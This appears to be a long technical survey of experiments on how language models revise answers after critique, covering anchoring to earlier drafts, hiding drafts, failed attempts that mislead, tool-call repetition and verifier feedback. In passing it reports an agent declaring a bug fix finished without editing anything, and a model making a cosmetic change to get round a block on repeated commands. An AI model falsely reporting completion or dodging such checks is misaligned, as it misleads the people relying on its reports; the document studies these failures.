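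In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) separate two things a critique can provide: the standard an answer has to meet, and the places where it falls short. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten items, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every item. Four rounds of unaided revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 29.5% to 31.3%. When it was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed, it reached 75.8%. When the feedback named the failed items, it reached 94.7%, so the checklist alone provided about 70% of the benefit of that feedback. When the feedback named only half of the items, models fixed those and struggled with the rest.

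On the domain-reasoning tasks, most of what the critic with the grading criteria told the model was not literally new. It was mostly pointing out rules that the model had been given and had not applied. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the requirements in *CL-bench* and traced those about format, procedure and validity back to the prompt. They found a source in the prompt for 95.5% of these requirements and could rule one out for only 0.4%. However, a reader could infer just 23.3% from the user's question alone, and the rest were scattered through the long document above it. Similarly, in the invented medical summary, the figure of 84 patients was in the attached report from the start.

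A model can find many of these rules itself if the system asks for them before it answers. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the requirements, write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised the share of tasks solved across the whole benchmark from 22.6% to 28.1%, while a general critique with a similar amount of computation reached only 22.7%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model wrote its answer first and used the list only for repairs, which solved 23.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first answer fixes a structure that later patches can't easily change.

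In other cases, the prompt clearly lacks information the model needs. Yen and colleagues found 15 coding tasks whose tests called a function that the instructions never named, and excluded them from their main coding comparisons. On one of these, the naming task that Qwen3 Coder Flash never passed, Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on its second attempt. Independent attempts could succeed only by a lucky guess at the name, however long the model thought.

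Qwen's failure shows that having the missing fact isn't always enough. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a critic that could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. The critic explained what had gone wrong without revealing the final answer, and each model had up to ten rounds of feedback. Detailed explanations helped Llama 4 Maverick solve 73.3% of a set of competition maths problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback. For the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved, a model used as a classifier attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the dataset, to not using clear, accurate feedback.

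Some of what the researchers call resistance may be inability. A model that can't carry out a calculation will get it wrong even after someone points to the faulty step. On an artificial multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20%. Other failures look more like anchoring, because models often returned to the same one or two wrong options on multiple-choice questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried improved the results but didn't close the gap.

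These experiments strongly support giving the model an informative critique, but offer weaker support for also showing it the earlier draft. In the domain-reasoning comparison, the models given a critique also saw their earlier answers, while the models making independent attempts saw neither. Yen and colleagues never tested the critique alone, so the rise to 73.8% could be due entirely to the critique. They found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success on some benchmarks, which suggests that the full attempts sometimes contain something useful.

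## Hiding a model's earlier answers from it

To isolate the draft's effect, an experiment has to keep the critique and hide the draft. The closest controlled tests use multiple-choice questions, where the "draft" is the option the model chose and the "critique" is someone else's opinion about which option is right. This is very different from revising a summary, but it measures exactly how much more likely a model is to keep its answer when it can see it.

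### The first answer shown or covered

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. After choosing, the model saw the question again with advice from a fictitious second model, and could keep or change its choice. The prompt stated the second model's accuracy, from 50% (chance) to 100%, and the advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer. In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer. In the other half, "xx" replaced that answer and the prompt explained the substitution.

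Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt showed "xx" instead. The gap was widest when the advice disagreed with the first answer, with a change rate of 39.2% when that answer was shown and 85.0% when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

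Gemma might have copied the letter without rereading the question. To check this, the researchers switched to a task that the model always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its real ones, so it must have taken the question into account. It still kept about a quarter of the planted answers, though that average includes trials in which the advice supported the wrong number.

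The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed a visible answer 33.2% of the time and a hidden one 31.3%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from a drive for self-consistency, not from merely seeing an earlier answer.

### A changed answer is not always a corrected one

Some of the extra changes have nothing to do with the advice. When Gemma was shown neither its first answer nor any advice, its second answer still differed about 12.5% of the time. (This figure is calculated from the 32.5% average across the three conditions of disagreement, agreement and no advice, given 85.0% for disagreement and almost nothing for agreement.) Random sampling and small differences between the two prompts can cause such changes. GPT-4o's answers changed 35.2% of the time in the same condition, compared with 0.7% when it was shown its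 first answer.

Changes of this kind don't necessarily improve accuracy. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly and draws its second answer independently of the first. It will go from right to wrong on $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 19\%$ of questions and from wrong to right on another 19%. More than a third of its answers will change, but its accuracy will still be 75%. GPT-4o scored 78% on its version of the task, and the same calculation gives 34% changed answers, close to the 35.2% observed. Real questions vary in difficulty, which lowers the predicted figure, so the altered prompt probably caused some of the changes too.

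Hiding the answer also exposed a second bias. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a model should have after hearing disagreeing advice. If the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other one, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63.$$

When Gemma's answer was hidden from it, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, a fall of that size would leave its confidence at 0.37, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes. Even when the prompt described the advice as no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below about 0.77.

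Showing the model its first answer partly offset this overreaction. After disagreeing advice, Gemma's confidence in that answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o, which changed its answer after disagreeing advice 87.9% of the time when the answer was hidden and 83.8% of the time when it was visible.

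### Hiding lets in bad critiques as well as good ones

These results measure changes and confidence, so they don't show whether hiding produces better answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on exam questions it answered correctly only some of the time. A note from "another participant" named one of four options, with or without an argument for it. In one version, the note came straight after the question. In another, it came after the model's own earlier reasoning and answer.

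| Outcome | Note | Earlier answer absent | Earlier answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer corrected | None | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Wrong answer corrected | Right option, no argument | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answer corrected | Right option, true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Correct answer lost | Wrong option, no argument | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct answer lost | Wrong option, false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |

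Without its earlier answer, the model followed the note far more often, whether the note was right or wrong. Hiding therefore pays only if the critic is right often enough. Suppose a share $q$ of bare notes correct a wrong answer and the rest attack a correct one. Hiding then changes the number of correct answers, in percentage points, by

$$56.9q - 25.7(1-q),$$

which is positive once $q$ passes 31%. When the notes come with arguments, the threshold rises to 45%, and the possible gain is smaller because a good argument usually works even with the old answer in view. These thresholds apply to one model on borderline questions. The comparison isn't perfectly clean either, since only the prompts with an earlier answer asked the model whether it wanted to keep or change it.

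Ni also disagrees with Kumaran and colleagues about whether ownership matters. Ni found that crediting the same worked solution to another participant protected a correct answer about as well as presenting it as the model's own. The results may differ because Gemma saw only a letter, while Qwen saw a chain of reasoning, which can persuade a model regardless of who wrote it. Relabelling a draft as somebody else's work may therefore not weaken anchoring.

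Hiding a model's earlier answer is most dangerous when all the remaining evidence in the context supports a wrong one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted agents agree on a wrong answer to a factual question that the tested model had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89% when the words "(answer submitted)" replaced it. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that a visible draft can be the main thing that keeps a model from abandoning a correct answer.

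Results from Huang and Zhang (2026) suggest that removing a draft's reasoning while leaving its conclusion visible would leave much of the anchoring intact. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, they tested current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on short moral dilemmas, planting a first verdict and then asking for a final one with no pushback in between. They also calculated a baseline, which was how often the second answer would differ if it ignored the first completely. When the planted verdict was one that the model itself gave only occasionally, the models changed it 53% as often as the baseline if it came without reasons, and 37% to 40% as often if it came with them. The experiment recorded whether the verdict changed, not whether it was right, so these figures measure only anchoring.

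### Leaving answers out of real conversations

Chat systems normally resend the whole conversation to the model with each new message, including the model's own replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need all of this. They had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next reply in 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges, using different contexts. GPT-5 compared each reply with one based on the full history, judging quality and whether the reply stayed on topic. In the table, "comparable" means the shorter context did better, no differently or only slightly worse.

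| Context | Earlier user messages | Earlier answers | Comparable quality | Comparable focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All | All | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Summaries | All | One sentence for each | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | The latest | The latest | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User turns only | All | A placeholder for each | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | None | None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

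Summaries and the last exchange often matched the full history while using roughly an eighth of the context. Summaries sometimes did better, because models with the full text tended to repeat their old replies. With summaries, the typical reply was about 25% shorter. Removing the answers entirely lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's messages as well lowered it a lot.

The weaker result, from showing the model only user turns, is the most relevant to revision because that setting hides every draft. Keeping the last exchange leaves the latest draft visible, much like a history reset. The averages also include many messages that don't ask for a revision. Huang and colleagues found that a model could answer 36.4% of user turns from the current message alone, and hiding old answers can hardly hurt on those turns.

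The earlier answers in the main comparison also came from the original chat logs, so the tested models mostly saw answers written by another model. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own answers instead, the models often did about as well with the user turns alone as with the full history.

They also describe cases where an old answer made the new one worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map of points, and later asked to use t-SNE instead. When the model had its old answer in context, it carried a UMAP distance setting into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the old answer was hidden.

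Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a classifier, found carry-over of this kind in 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies. In the most common form, which resembles a cosmetic revision, the model keeps following its earlier answer after the user has asked for something else. For example, when one user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version of the code.

To test whether long contexts in general caused the carry-over, Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies in the three largest categories, replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The classifier found no carry-over in the new replies. This does not fully rule out length as the main cause, because some flags would probably have disappeared even if GPT-5.2 had rewritten those replies with the original history.

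A system doesn't have to apply one rule to every turn. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability $\hat{P}$ that the judge would prefer a reply written with the earlier answers in view. It then subtracts a penalty for their length:

$$S = \hat{P} - \lambda\,\frac{l}{\bar{l}}.$$

Here $l$ is the number of tokens in the earlier answers, $\bar{l}$ is the average across all turns, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily token use counts. The system keeps the answers when $S$ reaches a chosen threshold. With GPT-5.2, this retained over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens. A 13% saving is much smaller than an eightfold reduction, so avoiding nearly all performance loss apparently requires keeping the old answers much of the time.

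### Repeated work on the same text

Hiding looks worse when every turn revises the same piece of work. Yen and colleagues ran matched attempts in which the model saw either all of its earlier attempts or a summary of them, with the same task, feedback, grader and number of attempts. On two coding benchmarks, summaries raised success by 1.8 and 0.5 percentage points, too little to matter. On the other tasks they cost more:

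- 6.1 points on domain reasoning.
- 7.2 points on research reports.
- 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

A likely reason is that an earlier attempt records what already works. A model can rebuild a short function from the task description and the latest test results, but a medical answer has to satisfy many criteria at once, and a summary may omit the sentence that satisfied one of them. Success fell by only 0.5 points on AdvancedIF, a benchmark of detailed instructions where the same loss might be expected, probably because there was little room for a difference. Models with detailed feedback solve nearly every AdvancedIF task within five attempts, and these runs allowed ten.

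The evidence for the large losses is limited, since the domain-reasoning and HealthBench figures each come from two models, on 30 and 60 tasks respectively. Yen and colleagues don't say how the summaries were written, and a summary that listed every satisfied requirement might do much better than one that described the attempt in general terms.

These results are still better evidence about revision than the chat results, because here the model always had a failed attempt and feedback on it. A one-sentence summary of the earlier answer is often enough when the conversation moves on to new questions, but it is riskier when the model has to deliver a long answer again with two things changed.

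### Critiques that depend on the draft

Whether hiding the draft can work depends partly on how the critique is written. A model with the trial report can follow "Give absolute figures" without seeing the draft, because the instruction describes the finished summary. "Shorten the second paragraph" describes a change to the draft, so a model that can't see the draft has no information about what that paragraph covers or how long it is. It may write a short second paragraph about something else and appear to have complied.

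The conversations that Huang and colleagues collected include both kinds. One user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working," which no model could act on without the earlier list. Another asked for a data storage plan and then replied with specific requirements, including how little data they expected to add each year. The researchers class that reply as answerable from scratch, and most of it is. But the user also told the model not to "get this granular", and a model that can't see the first plan has to guess how much detail was too much.

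Error messages from code can be mixed in the same way. An expected output applies to any new program, but "index out of range on line 12" is almost useless to a model that can't see line 12.

A critic that can see the draft can often rewrite its comments so that they stand alone:

| Comment on the draft | Problem once the draft is hidden | Version that stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Give absolute figures" | None | The same |
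| "Shorten the second paragraph" | The model can't tell what to shorten | "Cover the side effects in one sentence of at most ten words" |
| "Make it less formal" | The model has nothing to compare with | "Write for patients, in everyday words" |
| "Delete 'The treatment saves lives'" | The comment repeats the faulty claim | "Make no claim about deaths, which the trial did not measure" |

In the last row, the critique quotes the draft's worst sentence, so the model can read that sentence even though the draft is hidden. If a critic quotes every fault, the model sees only the draft's bad passages. Single-line planted verdicts roughly halved the rate of change in Huang and Zhang's experiment, so even a short quotation may anchor the new version.

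Standalone comments about faults also leave out what the critic liked. For the medical summary, the critic would have to add "mention the side effects in 3 patients", even though the draft already did this correctly. Each added instruction makes the model less likely to lose something good, but also reveals more of the old draft.

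## Failed drafts that still mislead after being marked wrong

If a draft has to stay in the context, the obvious precaution is to tell the model that the draft is wrong. Most revision prompts already imply this, since a critique lists faults. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a warning works. The title is their term for how a failed attempt in the context pulls new answers towards similar errors.

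### Solving a problem beside a wrong solution

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths problems, two sets of exam questions, a code-reasoning benchmark and a number puzzle. On each task, eight open models first attempted the problems from a clean start, and the three best supplied the drafts. The researchers kept only problems on which those three together gave at least two right and two wrong answers, to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. This left 13 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American school maths contest.

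Each model then answered every remaining problem 16 times with no draft in the prompt, 16 times with one wrong draft and 16 times with two. The prompt gave no indication of whether a draft was right. Its instructions were to check the draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

The drafts often came from other models. On AIME 2025 they all came from GPT-OSS-120B and two sizes of Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, so GPT-5 was never shown its own mistakes. The drafts still had a lot of influence, whereas an answer credited to another model had none in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Here, each draft was a whole worked solution with no author named.

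When given one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 51.9% to 18.8%, GPT-5's from 87.5% to 81.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small, at 12 and 8 fewer correct answers out of 208. On the other three contests, GPT-5's change ranged from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall on two of them. The published AIME 2025 figures for Gemini 3 Pro are identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three conditions, which may be a copying error.

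Most of GPT-OSS-20B's collapse on AIME 2025 depended on combining the wrong draft with a compulsory check. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues report that the model scored 46.6% when the prompt contained the same kind of wrong draft but no instruction to check it, only 5 points below a clean start. The draft alone did more harm on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the model scored 47.0% from a clean start, 26.7% with a draft it didn't have to check and 16.9% with one it did.

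Cheng and colleagues also tested a setup closer to ordinary revision, in which GPT-OSS-20B revised its own latest answer over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually declined, while voting over independent solutions became steadily more accurate.

### Measuring inherited structure

A model can follow a draft's reasoning without copying its words, and the text-similarity measures in earlier sections would not detect that. Cheng and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Game of 24, where the player combines four whole numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where the branches meet. *Tree edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into another.

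Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 5 and 8, and the wrong draft is $8 \times (5-2) + 1$, which makes 25. Here are three possible new answers:

| New answer | Result | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| $8 \times (5-2) \times 1$ | 24 | 1 |
| $8 \times (5-2) - 1$ | 23 | 1 |
| $(5+1) \times (8 \div 2)$ | 24 | 7 |

The first two answers change only the last operation, while the third uses a different idea. A short distance from the draft shows that the model kept the draft's structure, but not whether keeping it was a mistake, since the first answer is a good repair.

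Across the models tested, answers written with a wrong draft in view were closer to that draft than answers written from a clean start. The gap remained when the researchers deleted the sentence allowing the model to reuse sound ideas, so the models weren't simply following that permission. Seeing a wrong draft also lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 76.3% of the selected puzzles from a clean start and 32.9% with one wrong draft in view.

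### A warning helps some models

Cheng and colleagues tested a warning directly on six open models, using a prompt that repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer. They also picked out the responses from the unlabelled runs in which a model had itself judged the draft to be wrong. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 for four of the six models.

| Model | Clean start | Wrong draft, no label | Wrong draft, labelled | Model spotted the error |
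|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 17.7 | 43.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 46.9 | 53.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 71.4 | 80.6 |

The label recovered more than half of the loss for Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B. It had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with it, though it's unclear from the experiment why. On Game of 24, however, the label raised GPT-OSS-20B from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to its clean-start score of 78.3%, so a label that doesn't help a model on one task may help it on another.

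On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, five of the six models did better with a draft labelled wrong than from a clean start, probably because the questions have four options and the label eliminates one. A draft labelled wrong also eliminates an option on GPQA Diamond, but all six models scored lower with it than from a clean start.

The encouraging results in the last column of the table are hard to interpret. A model is more likely to spot an error on a problem it can already solve, so selecting those responses also selects easier problems. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 43.3% when it found the error itself and 17.7% when the prompt told it about the error every time. If knowing that the draft was wrong were enough, the second score should have been at least as high.

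Newer models also often notice a problem without fixing it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined the visible reasoning of eleven models on rebus puzzles, in which the shapes and positions of characters encode a phrase. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the reasoning traces that explicitly mentioned a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Removing the earlier reasoning made models significantly less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only modestly more likely to give a correct one. Some of the traces were very short, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, so most of its reasoning was probably hidden.

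### Separating the failed text from the error message

A warning can fail because the model doesn't understand it, or because the text of the failed attempt influences the model more than the warning does. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) separated these two explanations in the case of *tool calls*, the short commands a model writes to make software do something. An agent program usually adds a failed call and its error message to the context, then prompts the model to continue.

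Gumaan built the failing calls by making one small change to a correct call, such as writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact`. The experiment then measured how likely a model was to write exactly that failed call in three contexts: before the attempt, after the call and a neutral reply such as "Call recorded", and after the call and its real error message. If $C$ is the original context, $a$ the failed call, $n$ the neutral reply and $e$ the error message, the total change splits into two parts:

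$$\log\frac{p(a \mid C,a,e)}{p(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{p(a \mid C,a,n)}{p(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{p(a \mid C,a,e)}{p(a \mid C,a,n)}.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call's text in the context, and the second is the added effect of the error message. A useful error message would make the second term strongly negative.

Across six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the record of a failed tool call raised the natural log of the probability of repeating that call by about 17.4 on average, or a factor of about 2.8 per token. The text of the failed call contributed 14.5 of this increase, or 83%. The error message added another 2.8, so it also made the mistake slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test on short Python programs, real error messages did make the models less likely to repeat the failed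 code, but far too weakly to offset the effect of the code's text.

Under greedy decoding, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly on an average of 19% of items after the failure, compared with 0% before it. The rate after the failure was 43% for the smallest model, 27% for the largest and zero for two models of intermediate size.

Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the call's effect. Replacing it with "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well, which is good evidence that the benefit came from removing the call's text rather than from describing the failure.

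Gumaan also ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 tasks with greedy decoding. The table shows how often a failed call repeated an earlier one and how many tasks the model completed.

| What happened after a failure | Exact repeats | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error stayed in the context | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaced the call | 16% | 33% |
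| Call stayed, but software blocked an exact repeat | 8% | 42% |
| Both call and error disappeared | 80% | 33% |

Deleting everything led to the most repetition because it restored the original context, and greedy decoding then produced the same call again. The result is weak evidence about systems that use random sampling.

Less repetition did not lead to more completed tasks. In one run with exact repeats blocked, the model made only a cosmetic change to its faulty command, attaching pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat led to more completed tasks but no statistically clear drop in repeats, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this.

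### The same separation in a larger model

Gumaan's models are tiny by current standards. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3.6-27B and a specialist prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The models wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each started from a fixed failed proof and had four new tries at each theorem. The table shows the number of theorems solved.

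| What the prompt added to the theorem | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with both the proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

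The failed proof did serious harm even though the prompt said it had failed. A failed proof of a different theorem did no clear harm, so length and the mere presence of bad Lean code can't explain the effect. Copying fits better, since Qwen reproduced its own failed proof in 16.6% of new attempts and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When the prompt contained the unrelated proof instead, these rates fell to 0.6% and 1.6%.

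The error message made up for the harm for Qwen, but DeepSeek-Prover showed no recovery. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used an obsolete version of Lean, an unusually easy fault to point out and correct. On the other problems, the message's benefit was small and uncertain.

These results also include the comparison missing from Yen and colleagues' work, in which the model gets the feedback without the attempt. Hiding the proof made almost no difference to Qwen, which solved 41 theorems instead of 40, but raised DeepSeek-Prover from 12 to 30. This is some of the most direct evidence for hiding drafts. But once the proof was hidden, an error message from an unrelated problem worked about as well as the right one, probably because Lean's messages mostly refer to a particular proof. No form of feedback clearly beat simply telling the model to write a correct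 proof.

### Rewriting or filtering the draft first

If a warning isn't enough, a system can clean up the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, one call to the model corrects the draft, and a second call solves the problem with the corrected draft in its context. The weakness is that the first call still has the wrong draft in its context.

Filtering takes three calls. The model first sees only the problem and writes a general strategy, without any calculations. It then also sees the draft and lists only the steps that are correct and fit the strategy. Finally, it solves the problem using that list instead of the draft.

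The final prompt in both methods omits the instruction to check the draft, so the fair baseline is a wrong draft without that instruction.

| Task and model | Clean start | Wrong draft, no check | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 46.6 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 34.1 | 38.0 | 53.8 |
| AIME 2025, Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 62.5 | 73.6 | 84.1 |
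| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |

Filtering usually recovered far more than rewriting, probably because the model chose its strategy before it saw the draft. But on the code-reasoning benchmark, rewriting restored GPT-OSS-20B to its clean-start score of about 61%, while filtering left it at 50%.

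Cheng and colleagues say either method takes at least twice the usual computation, and each extra draft needs its own rewriting or filtering step. That isn't worthwhile for these problems, because a clean start takes one call and scores about as well as filtering in most rows of the table. Where filtering did better, as with Nemotron-32B, a vote over three clean attempts might have done better still.

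Filtering makes more sense when the draft contains something that a clean start could lose. In the invented medical summary, it could keep the sentence about side effects and drop the claim about saving lives. But the model must recognise which parts are sound, and the wrong drafts kept models from doing that in many of these tests.

### Training a model to start afresh

Cheng and colleagues also tried to train a model to abandon bad drafts. They chose GPT-OSS-20B, which had the worst losses, and built 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Each wrong-draft example joined two pieces of the model's own reasoning, a check that correctly rejected the draft and a solution written without seeing any draft. Each correct-draft example showed the model approving the draft and reusing its answer.

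| Contest | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

HMMT is a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Training raised scores with wrong drafts on every contest, but the gain was large only on AIME 2024. Training also lowered scores with correct drafts by 22 to 28 points. On three of the four contests, the trained model's scores with a correct draft were close to or below its clean-start scores, as if it had largely stopped benefiting from the draft.

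The trade is worthwhile only if enough drafts are wrong. If a share $q$ of drafts are wrong, training changes accuracy on AIME 2025 by $1.9q - 24.5(1-q)$ points, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 93%. The threshold is about 81% for both HMMT contests and 49% for AIME 2024. A system that revises only after a reliable critic has found a fault might meet the higher thresholds, but one that revises every draft probably wouldn't.

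Removing the instruction to check the draft worked better than training. Given a wrong draft without that instruction, the untrained model scored 41.3%, 46.6%, 30.1% and 42.3% on the four contests, slightly above the trained model on AIME 2024 and well above it on the other three. For anyone using GPT-OSS-20B on this kind of problem, deleting the instruction is worth trying before training the model.

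Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer gained 1.9 to 5.0 points, less than the targeted training. Planting mistakes in the training prompts may work better. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) did this with small open models in *Pigeonholing* and report scores under misleading contexts 43% to 60% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their tests gave the model no sign that the earlier answer was wrong, so they don't show whether this training also makes a warning more effective.

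### When the record of a failure is useful

Evidence from stronger models on realistic work is less discouraging. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini try to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects. It made six attempts at each bug, and 181 attempts failed. The researchers then restored the original code and retried each failure with different information in the prompt.

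A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. A retry that included a shortened transcript of the failed attempt, marked as a failure, fixed 39.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a penalty as large as the one in the Lean experiments would probably have shown up. In a follow-up, retries with the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the failures than retries with only a notice that the last attempt had failed. With the larger GPT-5.4, the transcript also led to more fixes than the notice, but not significantly more.

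Unlike a failed proof, a transcript of this kind can record which files the agent opened and what the tests printed, which a fresh attempt would have to rediscover. Some failed attempts also contain little to copy. In one, the agent declared the task finished without editing anything. Retries with the transcript were less likely to end that way, which may account for some of the gain.

Ye and colleagues then ran the projects' full test suites on the retries that had passed the tests for the original bug. Retries given the previous attempt's test results more often failed other tests that the developers' fix passes. These failures reduced the apparent benefit of the transcript, and a check limited to the reported bug would have missed them.

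## Exact feedback and outputs that keep repeating

Lean's error messages helped Qwen but had no effect on DeepSeek-Prover, even though the messages are always correct. The cause could be how the messages describe the problem or how the model responds to them. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues ruled out bad feedback by choosing tasks where a program can list everything wrong with a text.

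### Three kinds of rule

The tasks fall into three families, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** the text must have an exact number of words, between 10 and 500, and contain three to five given words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** certain words must appear, occupy given positions or end given sentences.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a set number of sentences, and must also avoid certain words or keep every sentence within a range of lengths.

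A program called a *verifier* checks each draft and reports every rule the draft still breaks. For a length task, the report gives the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. If the target for the medical summary were 30 words, the report on the 27-word draft would show that it needs three more. A draft passes or fails by the same rules, so the feedback can't point the model towards the wrong goal.

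Each of 19 models wrote a first draft and then revised it up to eight times, stopping once a draft passed. The context contained all earlier drafts and reports. The table shows the percentage of cases that eight of the models solved with the first draft and by the end.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
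| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 → 88.1 | 16.0 → 42.9 | 56.9 → 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2 → 10.4 | 22.9 → 26.3 | 48.5 → 62.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

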